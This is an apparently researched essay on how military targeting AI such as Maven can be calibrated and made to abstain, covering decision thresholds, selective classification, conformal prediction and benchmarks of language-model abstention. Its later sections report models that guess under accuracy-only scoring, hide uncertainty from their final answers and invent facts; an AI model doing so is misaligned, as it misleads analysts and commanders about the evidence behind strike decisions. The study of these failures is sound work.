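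Retraining can help a model adapt to new conditions. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how the American team supporting Ukraine gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain their algorithms overnight. The team cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. Each retraining also changes how the model's confidence scores relate to its accuracy, so engineers have to recheck calibration with fresh labels.

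### Why targeting rarely supplies the true labels

Checking calibration requires knowing what each object really was. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a targeting cell may never learn what was in a truck. The strike destroys much of the evidence, often in territory that the military's own investigators can't safely enter. Video of the aftermath usually comes from above, as the original footage did. A large secondary explosion would suggest that the truck carried munitions, but its absence would not prove that the cargo was something harmless, such as pipes.

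One disputed case dates from the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Shabibi (2026), in the Airwars investigation *Maven's dawn*, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers going home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the results.

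If Barakat's account is right, the men in the vehicle were civilians, but a test of the detector would still count the detection as correct because there was a vehicle. Calibration on the label "vehicle" does not measure how often such vehicles are hostile. To measure that, the military would have to verify who was in each one, and in Barakat's case the two sides still disagree.

The number of American strikes that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified, Shabibi writes, so outsiders cannot check a sample themselves. Checking every output is also impossible because of the volume. According to Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's vision models had made billions of detections by November 2025, so checking even one in a million would mean thousands of investigations.

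Militaries can use analysts' judgements as labels instead, since analysts already review Maven's detections. But the calibration test would then measure how often the analysts agree with the model. One officer quoted by Kraus described approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession with "Accept. Accept. Accept." If reviewers approve 95% of what a model marks, a stated confidence of 95% will look perfectly calibrated, however many of the marks are wrong. A better test would have analysts label the images before seeing the model's answer, though they could still misread the same tarpaulin.

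A few hundred verified cases are enough for a useful test. A military would need roughly 460 to establish, within about two percentage points, that labels with 95% stated confidence are right 95% of the time. It would need about 300, without a single error, to support a claim of at least 99% accuracy. The cases must be a random sample, and each set of conditions needs its own sample, because results from a desert summer do not show how the model performs in snow.

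A military can get some true labels by filming its own vehicles and hired civilian trucks on a test range, where it knows what each one carries. It can also inspect sites after its forces take control of an area, and interview survivors and local officials about a random sample of strikes. But the easiest objects to verify tend to be the easiest to recognise. In Ukraine, engineers retrained Maven on the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and the identity of those tanks was hardly in doubt. A model could be well calibrated on them and still be badly overconfident about a pickup truck in a village.

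## When a model should abstain

A model with accurate probabilities still needs a rule for acting on them. If the truck at dusk has a 72% chance of carrying rockets, the software could recommend it as a target, dismiss it as harmless, or abstain so that somebody looks again. The best choice depends on the consequences of each mistake and of waiting.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when to abstain comes from C. K. Chow, who developed it in papers from 1957 and 1970, starting with machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can reject a smudged letter instead of guessing. The rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss, meaning the severity of a mistake multiplied by its probability. Chow assumed that all mistakes are equally severe. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, derives the rule for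 mistakes of unequal severity, which is the version targeting needs.

Let p be the probability that the truck is a lawful target, F the cost of a false recommendation, M the cost of a missed target and d the cost of abstaining. If correct answers cost nothing, the expected costs are:

- recommend: (1 − p) × F
- dismiss: p × M
- abstain: d

Recommending costs no more than abstaining when (1 − p) × F ≤ d, and dismissing costs no more than abstaining when p × M ≤ d. Rearranging gives two bars:

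recommend if p ≥ 1 − d ÷ F

dismiss if p ≤ d ÷ M

The model should abstain when its confidence falls between the thresholds for dismissing a target and recommending it. Like dismissal, abstention gives the commander no recommendation, but it keeps the case open. The penalties in this table are invented, and only their ratios matter.

| F | M | d | Dismiss at or below | Recommend at or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
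| 100 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 50 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

In the first row, abstaining does little harm, so the model should answer only when it is nearly sure, and the truck at 0.72 gets another look. As d rises, the abstention range shrinks from both ends. It vanishes when d reaches F × M ÷ (F + M), about 9.1 here, and the software then dismisses the truck even though it probably carries rockets. A way of looking again that keeps d low therefore protects friendly troops as well as builders.

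The two bars meet at F ÷ (F + M). Schmitt and Schauss's first formula reduces to the same fraction, with the value of the target in place of M, so a valuable enough target could justify a strike on weak evidence. Chow's rule gives a different result when abstaining is possible. In the fourth row, the target is worth five times as much, but the bar for recommending stays at 0.98 and only the bar for dismissal moves. As long as the penalty for looking again stays low, a more valuable target justifies more looking but does not reduce the certainty needed to recommend a strike.

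Lowering F has a much larger effect. Suppose developers assume human reviewers will catch four out of five false recommendations, so they cut F from 100 to 20. With d at 2, the bar for recommending falls to 0.90. If there is no time to look again, it falls to 0.67, and the software recommends the truck. If the reviewers catch very few mistakes, both bars are far too low.

A single value of d is also too simple for a moving target, because a real rocket truck may drive away during the second look, while a builder's truck can leave without any military loss. If abstaining carries a loss of 8 on a real target and 2 on a civilian one, with F and M at 100 and 10, Hu's general formulas put the thresholds at 0.50 for abstaining and about 0.92 for recommending. Time pressure alone can't lower the threshold for recommending below 0.91 with these values. Lowering it further requires changing F or M,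 which organisations can misjudge.

Outsiders can't easily work out those judgements from a model's behaviour. Hu shows that different sets of penalties can produce the same decisions when a classifier can abstain. The thresholds in the first row, for example, fit a penalty for a false recommendation that is ten times the penalty for a missed target. They fit equally well with penalties of 197 for a false recommendation and 8 for a missed target, a ratio of about 25, if abstaining carries a penalty of 4 on a real target and 1 on a civilian one. A military that wants others to review its thresholds would have to publish the penalties behind them.

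### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule assumes p is known, but a model only estimates it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule requires knowing only which side of each threshold p falls on, not its exact value. With thresholds at 0.20 and 0.98, a model that reports 0.4 when the truth is 0.7 still correctly abstains.

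An error near the upper threshold is much more serious. If a model reports 0.98 when the true probability is 0.90, each recommendation has an expected loss of 10, five times the loss from abstaining. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results with them on remote-sensing images. Separate thresholds would suit a model that is overconfident about rocket carriers but not about civilian trucks.

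### Selective risk and coverage

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that in many applications people can't put meaningful numbers on these costs. Their alternative is to choose an acceptable error rate and then answer as many cases as possible without exceeding it. This requires two measurements. Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

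coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong answers ÷ cases answered

Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both coverage (the share of cases the model answers) and risk (the error rate on those answers), and a risk-coverage curve plots one against the other. The figures below come from *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019), where an ordinary classifier sorted small photographs into ten categories and withheld its least confident answers. The last column converts the paper's percentages into counts.

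| Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 679 |
| 95% | 4.55% | 432 |
| 90% | 2.89% | 260 |
| 80% | 1.05% | 84 |
| 70% | 0.42% | 29 |

The first 500 abstentions remove 247 wrong answers, so about half of them prevent an error. Going from 80% to 70% coverage requires another 1,000 abstentions and removes only 55 wrong answers, because the model would have classified nearly all of those images correctly. Whether the extra abstentions are worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with an unnecessary abstention, which the curve doesn't show.

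A perfect selector would withhold the 679 wrong answers first and make no mistakes at 93% coverage. Rabanser divides the gap between real and perfect selectors into five sources of error, including inherently ambiguous images, which no selector can fix, and confidence scores that rank cases in the wrong order.

Selective risk, the error rate on the cases a model answers, can be misleading when targets are rare. Suppose a model answers 900 cases, correctly dismisses 890 as civilian and recommends the other ten as targets, of which five are civilian. Its selective risk is 0.6%, but half its recommendations are wrong. A military buyer should ask for the error rate on the recommendations alone.

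### Choosing a threshold that guarantees an error rate

A curve measured on one sample may look good by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv designed a procedure that allows for this, using a trained classifier and a set of labelled cases that played no part in its training:

1. Choose a target error rate, such as 1%, and a small acceptable chance δ that the guarantee will fail. They used 0.001.
2. Sort the held-out cases by the model's confidence.
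3. Set a trial threshold at the middle of the list, and count the wrong answers above it.
4. Calculate the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few wrong answers.
5. If this upper limit is below the target, lower the threshold to answer more cases. Otherwise raise it. Then repeat from step 3, halving the remaining range each time.

The limit in step 4 is the value of b that solves:

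Σ C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ ÷ k

The sum runs from j = 0 to the number of wrong answers, n is the number of cases above the threshold, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. Dividing δ by k, the number of thresholds tried, compensates for each trial being another chance of a lucky result.

On the ten-category photographs, a model with a target error rate of 1% had an actual error rate of 0.92% on new images and answered 79% of them. Abstention was much more common on ImageNet, a harder collection with 1,000 categories. A more advanced network could answer only 26% of those images with a 2% target error rate and 49% with a 5% target. A military that demanded a 2% error rate on difficult imagery might similarly find that its software abstained most of the time.

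The procedure also needs a lot of labelled data. With 1,000 held-out cases, ten trial thresholds and δ at 0.001, guaranteeing a 1% error rate requires at least 917 answers without a mistake. *Learn then Test* (2021) describes another way to get such guarantees, but its ImageNet demonstration allowed a 15% error rate and a 10% chance that the guarantee would fail, which is far too loose for choosing what to strike.

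Even a valid guarantee limits only the average error rate. Suppose software makes 900 recommendations that are each 99.5% likely to be right and 100 that are each 85% likely to be right. Its overall error rate is just under 2%, so it meets a 2% target. Under Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.98, the software would have withheld the 100 weaker recommendations. The average is little help to a commander deciding on one of those 100 cases, where the chance of a mistake is 15%, and the legal duty to verify applies to each attack.

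The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. It applies to the overall error rate, and Geifman and El-Yaniv left separate control of false positives and false negatives to later research. One way to control the share of recommendations that are wrong is to apply their procedure only to the cases a model would recommend as targets.

### Training the selector with the classifier

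Setting a confidence threshold on a finished classifier has a weakness, because engineers trained the classifier to answer every case. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, reviews work arguing that this approach is generally suboptimal unless the classifier is already as good as the data allow. One alternative is to train a separate rejector alongside the classifier. Another is to add "reject" to the list of labels, so that the model abstains whenever that label gets the highest score. In principle, a learned rejector could learn that a classifier often misidentifies covered trucks at dusk, even when its confidence is high.

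SelectiveNet is a network of this kind. A shared body processes the image, one output predicts the label, and a second output gives a score between 0 and 1 for whether to answer. Training minimises:

selective risk + λ × max(0, c − coverage)²

Here c is the coverage the engineers want, and λ sets how heavily training penalises a shortfall. Without the second term, the network could reduce its errors by answering almost nothing. A third output, used only in training, classifies every image. This prevents the network from ignoring difficult images before it has learned useful features from them.

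At 90% coverage, SelectiveNet reduced the selective risk from 2.89% to 2.43%, or about 41 fewer wrong answers in 9,000. This gain is useful but modest for a more complicated system. Engineers also have to train a new version for each coverage level, so a commander can't simply adjust the coverage when the situation changes.

The coverage target is a greater concern in targeting because it amounts to a quota. A network trained to answer 90% of cases learns to answer that many even if fewer are clear enough. Its actual coverage may also differ from the level set in training. A version trained for 75% coverage answered 80% of new images until Geifman and El-Yaniv readjusted its threshold. That adjustment needs only unlabelled images, which militaries have plenty of, but it doesn't show how many of the answers are right.

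### The likelihood-ratio method

A 2025 method keeps the finished classifier and changes how the software ranks its answers. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics about the best way to decide between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier is right and that it is wrong, and the best score for an input x is:

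s(x) = p_c(x) ÷ p_w(x)

The numerator measures how common inputs like x are among cases the classifier gets right, and the denominator does the same for cases it gets wrong. Ranking by this ratio lets through the fewest wrong answers for any given rate of withheld correct ones. Ordinary confidence would produce the same ranking if it always matched the true chance of being right, but it often doesn't.

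Nobody knows the true ratio, so Heng and Soh estimate it from distances. They measure how far the network's internal representation of a new image is from those of training images that the classifier labelled correctly and incorrectly. An image gets a high score if it is close to the correctly labelled images and far from the mislabelled ones. In their best version for CLIP, a model that matches images to text, they add the gap between the classifier's two highest raw scores.

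They tested the combined score on ImageNet and on altered collections with the same categories, including sketches and corrupted photographs. Averaged over all coverage levels and collections, CLIP's selective risk fell from 8.4% with ordinary confidence to 5.0% with the combined score. Using only the gap between the two highest scores lowered it to 5.7%, so this very simple change accounts for most of the improvement. The combined score barely helped on product reviews.

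These results are encouraging for a classifier that moves from clear to hazy weather, but they are weaker evidence for use on a battlefield, where new kinds of vehicle appear and an enemy builds decoys to resemble the targets the classifier recognises best. A better ranking also does not establish an error rate, so engineers still have to choose a threshold using labelled cases from the conditions in which they will use the model.

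### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the set will contain the true label. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) describes a simple version. Engineers score each held-out case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label, so a high score means the model gave that label a low probability.

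Suppose engineers have 99 held-out cases and want a 90% guarantee. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th, which might be 0.80. For each new case, the set then includes every label with a probability of at least 0.20. A truck with probabilities of 0.72 for "rocket carrier" and 0.28 for "civilian truck" gets both labels, so the software abstains. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05, only "rocket carrier" would remain, and the software could recommend the truck.

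The guarantee holds because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 held-out cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, whatever model produced it. A poor model must produce larger sets to meet the guarantee, so it abstains more often.

This argument also explains why the guarantee holds only on average. If 950 of 1,000 vehicles on a road near the front are military and 50 are civilian, the method can meet its 90% guarantee by including the true label in the sets for 900 military vehicles, even if it leaves "civilian" out of the set for every civilian vehicle. Singh and colleagues found that, in practice, the sets could contain the true label for less than 1% of cases in the rare class.

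One remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each true label. Across 15 datasets, from credit scoring to truck failures, this raised the share of rare-class cases whose sets included the true label by an average of 61.7 percentage points. None of the data were military, and all were tables of records, not images. A 99% guarantee for civilians requires at least 99 labelled civilian cases. With fewer, the software can keep the guarantee only by including "civilian" in every set, so it never recommends anything.

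A separate guarantee for civilians limits the share of civilians whom the software recommends as targets, but not the share of its recommendations that are wrong. In the village of 990 civilians and 10 fighters, a 1% limit still allows about ten false recommendations, as many as there are fighters.

The rank argument fails under distribution shift, because the new case no longer comes from the same source as the held-out cases. In the Air Force test, scores from the oblique-angle sensor would not have supported a guarantee for the overhead sensor. Some versions of conformal prediction adjust the cut-off as conditions change, but they need the true labels soon afterwards, and a targeting cell often never gets them.

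Singh and colleagues send a case to a person when its set has two labels or none, and they treat an empty set as a sign of an unusual input. That sign is unreliable with this type of score, because an empty set means only that no label reached its cut-off. A model that confidently mislabels an unfamiliar truck will still produce a set with one label.

### Unequal effects across groups

A higher threshold can improve a model's average accuracy while making it less accurate for some groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In each one, the models had learned a misleading shortcut. A model looking for fluid around the lungs, for example, could rely on the chest tubes that doctors use to treat it. It then did badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who were the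 most likely to need treatment.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as models abstained more. The group with the lowest initial accuracy benefited less, and sometimes not at all. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On three other datasets, the worst group's results were mixed. When models judged hair colour in celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as they abstained more.

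Withholding low-confidence answers can improve a model's overall accuracy while making it less accurate on a rare kind of case. Suppose a model has learned to treat a long load near a depot as rockets, and it is shown 100 builders' trucks parked near depots. It labels 40 correctly with 70% confidence and 60 incorrectly with 95% confidence. A 90% threshold withholds all 40 correct answers and keeps all 60 mistakes. If such trucks are rare, the model's overall accuracy can still improve.

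Jones and colleagues compared the models' actual abstention with a reference that kept the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but distributed them without regard to group. The worst-performing groups did substantially better under the reference, so the problem was not only a shortage of abstentions. Training for similar accuracy in every group largely corrected it, and abstention then helped every group. However, this training requires engineers to know which group each example belongs to, and they may not have thought of "builders near depots" as a group.

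A model may abstain more often on people who rarely appear in its training data, which could expose them to more surveillance and leave more decisions about them to analysts working without its help. It may also misidentify them with high confidence, in which case an abstention threshold does not protect them. For example, it could mistake herders carrying long staffs for armed men if most of its training footage of people with long objects showed armed men.

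In *Unequal Uncertainty*, a legal analysis of software for British lending and criminal justice, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) note that uncertain predictions tend to concentrate in under-represented groups, so a neutral threshold for abstaining can send those groups through a different process. They conclude that showing the prediction with a warning is legally preferable to withholding it, though they are unsure whether it leads to better decisions.

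The case against abstention in lending doesn't transfer well to targeting. A loan applicant may lose out when the software gives no answer, because the answer could have been favourable. Nobody gains from being recommended as a target, and if the default is to hold fire, a person is safer when the model abstains than when it recommends them with a warning attached. The exception is software that warns of civilians nearby, where frequent abstention would make civilians from an under-represented population easier to miss.

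Average results can hide either problem. If a group makes up 2% of the cases a model answers and the model is wrong in 30% of them, the group adds only 0.6 percentage points to the overall error rate. A military would need to measure coverage and selective risk separately for each region and way of life it expects to encounter. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% for each group would take roughly 900 verified recommendations per group, all of them correct. Where the military can't collect that many, it could switch off recommendations for the area, since a rule based on location doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

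## Training language models to say that the evidence is insufficient

A confidence threshold suits an image classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of labels, but the language models that summarise intelligence in systems such as Maven write free text. If an analyst asks what the truck near the depot is carrying, a language model may write a paragraph that gives the truck's route correctly, misidentifies the load and adds a guess about the driver. A single threshold can't separate the correct parts of that paragraph from the rest.

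Language models calculate probabilities for the next word or word fragment, not for the truth of a claim. Two wordings of the same claim, such as "the truck is carrying rockets" and "there are rockets on the truck", therefore get separate probabilities. Engineers can ask the model how confident it is, but a reply of "90%" is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that such answers are right 90% of the time. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, trained a small open model three times to state realistic confidence. Two of the three versions gave a confidence of 29% for nearly every answer.

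Another option is to show the model its own answer in a fresh conversation, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probability the model assigns to the "correct" option. Engineers can calibrate that number against labelled examples, as they would a classifier's score. Calibration matters because in Moon's tests a 75% threshold on the raw number did worse than never answering.

### How ordinary scoring rewards guessing

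*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because developers train and select them with tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises the expected score even when the chance of being right is only 5%. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

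Suppose two models know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. A cautious model answers those 60 and abstains on the rest, while a guessing model also tries the other 40 and gets 10 right. If only correct answers earn points, the guessing model scores 70 to the cautious model's 60, despite its 30 wrong answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong but still scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

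Their 2025 paper proposes a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining, where t is the confidence the model should have before it answers. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points:

| Probability of being right | Expected score, ordinary test | Expected score, t = 0.9 |
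|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −4.0 |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | −1.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

Abstaining scores zero in both columns, so a model that is 72% sure about the truck should answer on an ordinary test and abstain on the revised one. This matches Chow's rule when the loss from a wrong answer is ten times the loss from an abstention. On the revised test, the cautious model still scores 60, but the guessing model falls to −200.

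Kalai and colleagues think matching the penalty to real-world harm is impractical because the harm varies between uses. A military that buys a model for one kind of work can at least try to match them. For example, a confidence threshold of 0.98 requires a penalty of 49 points for a wrong answer.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues also want the scoring rule stated in the test, so that the model can adjust how often it abstains. In a 2026 study, they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to Moon, all four abstained more as the threshold t rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored lower than a model that never answered.

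Moon tested the idea on 12 versions of small open models. With the threshold t at 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. So if a model abstains often after being told to be careful, a buyer can't assume that it is applying the threshold.

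Applying the threshold outside the model worked better. Moon took each model's best guess and released it only if the calibrated probability of being correct exceeded a threshold. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the models answered 46%, 17% and 4% of questions, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were correct. But when Moon calibrated the method on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, it could do worse than never answering. Intelligence reports differ from trivia far more than two trivia sets differ from each other.

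### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or ask for an opinion. Others are unclear, depend on out-of-date information or leave out a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. *AbstentionBench* created some of the questions by deleting necessary facts from maths and science problems. The missing facts are like a load hidden under a tarpaulin, and the out-of-date information is like the old record of the Minab school.

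The main score was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and was right 88% of the time on a sample that people checked. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters did barely better than one with 8 billion.

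Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working before they answer, with the models they came from. Surprisingly, the reasoning models' abstention was 24% lower on average. It was lower even in maths and science, the subjects of much of the reasoning training. Allowing one model to write more working made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. The models often expressed uncertainty in their working but left it out of the final answer, which sometimes relied on invented facts.

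A likely cause is that reasoning training rewards correct final answers and gives nothing for recognising that a question has no answer. Results from Tülu 3, which has a released version for each training stage, support this explanation. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during the first two stages, then fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to say so.

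Instructions describing when to abstain raised recall without causing many needless abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this solves the underlying problem, and Moon's results support their doubt.

### Results for newer models

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six newer models that interpret images, using 6,069 pictures with instructions for a robot. They abstained in 41.3% of cases where the object in the instruction was missing, but in only 2.6% where it was ambiguous which object the instruction meant. An order to track "the truck by the depot" would be ambiguous in the same way if two trucks were parked there. More reasoning effort again reduced abstention, this time in GPT 5.4.

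*EarthRecord* (November 2026) is closer to targeting because its questions concern changes in satellite images. Models could reply "insufficient evidence" to any question, and that was the correct reply to 12 of them. *EarthRecord* ran each of those 12 three times. The other questions asked the model to recognise something or compute an answer.

| Model | Correct abstentions (of 36) | Wrong abstentions, recognition | Wrong abstentions, computation |
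|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 | 42.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 | 40.2% | 41.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash abstained correctly in only 5 of the 36 runs, so newer models still vary widely. The best results are much better than the AbstentionBench findings suggest, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison, and 12 questions is a small sample.

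GPT-6 Astra's perfect score in the first column looks less impressive given its wrong abstentions. On the recognition questions, it and GPT-6.1 Terra mostly abstained without viewing an image. An analyst learns nothing about the truck from a reply of "insufficient evidence" if the model has not opened the image. The software should therefore record which evidence the model examined before it abstained.

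### Training on examples of insufficient evidence

The most direct training method is to include examples whose correct answer is "insufficient evidence". Engineers could take a report that describes rockets on a truck, delete the sentence about the load, and train the model to answer the full version and abstain on the shortened one. The label depends on what the report supports, so a report of a truck under a tarpaulin is labeled "insufficient evidence" even if the truck later turns out to carry rockets. Such examples are therefore easier to collect than the verified outcomes that calibration requires.

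Training may make a model worse at abstaining if the data contains too few questions that lack context. The first training stage made Tülu 3 models worse at abstaining on such questions, and Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few of them.

Moon trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,276 trivia questions. The correct response was to abstain whenever the model's estimated chance of being right fell below a stated threshold, which was either 0.5 or 0.9 in training. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold it had not seen in training, even though a lower threshold should lead it to answer more. Training on four thresholds instead of two largely corrected this.

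The learned caution was also fragile. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered 1% of questions, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered at least 93%. The version trained on four thresholds had the same weakness. A busy officer could easily type that instruction, so any test of a trained model should include short, impatient requests. The original method did better on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the results for OLMo 3 don't rule out the method.

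### Rewarding calibrated confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. Engineers can make the reward depend on the model's stated confidence, q, as well as on whether the answer is right. One way is to subtract the squared gap between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is:

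p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²

The expected penalty is smallest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p. If a truck identification has a 72% chance of being right, stating 72% confidence gives an expected penalty of about 0.20, while claiming certainty raises it to 0.28. Over many examples, training should therefore push the model towards stating its actual chance of being right.

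Engineers can also reward abstention directly, but the results are mixed. In Moon's summary of earlier experiments, a single model that received the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it. Models trained separately for one penalty each did better, and beat an external threshold when penalties were high. In another experiment, a model ended up always abstaining. Separate training looks safer for a military, though commanders could then change the threshold only by switching to another version of the model.

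*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to follow an abstention with a clarification. That could be valuable in targeting, because staff can work out which sensor to send from "the load is not visible" but not from "I don't know".

Both kinds of reward require someone to know the right answer. A model trained only on exercises and test ranges could learn to be cautious there but remain overconfident in a war.

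### Checking each required condition

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) presents a method that divides a scientific claim into the conditions that must all hold for it to be true, rather than relying on a model's overall confidence. A separate language model then compares each condition with the available evidence and marks it as supported, contradicted or missing. The system accepts the claim only if the evidence supports every critical condition, and rejects it if the evidence contradicts any of them. Otherwise, it reports that there is not enough information.

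For the truck, the conditions might be that it is the vehicle seen at the depot, is carrying rockets and is now being used by enemy forces. If a report confirms the route but does not mention the load, the second condition is unconfirmed and the software withholds the recommendation. An analyst can also see which condition lacks evidence, but could not tell this from an overall score of 0.72.

Abdaljalil and colleagues tested the method with six language models on scientific claims and biomedical questions. The models differed only modestly in accuracy, but withholding the least confident answers substantially reduced errors while the system still answered a moderate share of cases.

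The method would need two changes for targeting. Its confidence score depends on the critical condition with the clearest evidence, so strong evidence about the route could hide weak evidence about the load. A targeting system should instead base the score on the condition with the weakest evidence. For biomedical questions, the method also allows a "yes" when the evidence supports just one critical condition and contradicts none, which would be far too permissive for a strike.

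The method also reproduces errors in its sources, so for a building like the Minab school it would need to further require recent evidence confirming the building's current use.

### Stopping partway through reasoning

A model's final answer often omits uncertainty that appeared in its reasoning, so another approach is to stop the model before it finishes answering. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attach a small network to a language model and train it to predict, from the model's internal state, whether the final answer will be correct. The network updates its prediction after each word or word fragment. If the predicted chance of success falls below a chosen threshold, the system stops and abstains.

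On a set of hard maths problems, the language model Qwen2.5 got 43% right when it answered everything. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, it got 91% of the rest right, compared with 75% for the best alternative method. The accuracy of a weaker model, Phi-3, rose from 16% to 64%, while the alternatives reached 34%.

These are among the strongest results for any of the methods, and the prediction doesn't depend on what the model writes about its own confidence. But the system achieved them by answering only one problem in ten, and 9% of Qwen2.5's answers were still wrong. The small network learned from maths problems whose answers a computer can check. It also needs access to the model's internals, so a military that rents a closed model would depend on the developer to install it.

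### Military tasks and the effect of reducing refusals

Public tests of abstention on military or intelligence tasks appear scarce. The argument about scoring should carry over to these tasks, because it follows from arithmetic and applies to any model that developers select for accuracy. The percentages are much less likely to, because most come from trivia, maths or science questions, where nobody is trying to deceive the model and the missing fact is often obvious once someone looks for it.

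Evidence from other professional work also suggests that a military can't rely on general accuracy rankings. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, in which "lack of data" was a possible verdict. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which verdicts needed checking. A reliability of 76% would be far too low for choosing what to strike.

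Military buyers have another reason to test abstention themselves. Many want models that refuse fewer lawful requests, and training a model to refuse less could also make it abstain less. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) found that reducing refusals in a military model also reduced its performance on military tasks. That result concerns general performance, but a model could keep most of its accuracy and still stop reporting when the evidence is insufficient.

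The closest evidence comes from *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026), which examines the internal representations of two small models when they decline to answer. The representations for refusing a harmful request and admitting a lack of knowledge partly overlapped. Weakening the tendency to refuse harmful requests also changed abstention on questions beyond the model's knowledge. In one example, a model that had been unsure about a fictional film character instead invented an actress who played the part. Because the overlap was only partial, it may be possible to reduce refusals without losing abstention. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this side effect in a military model.

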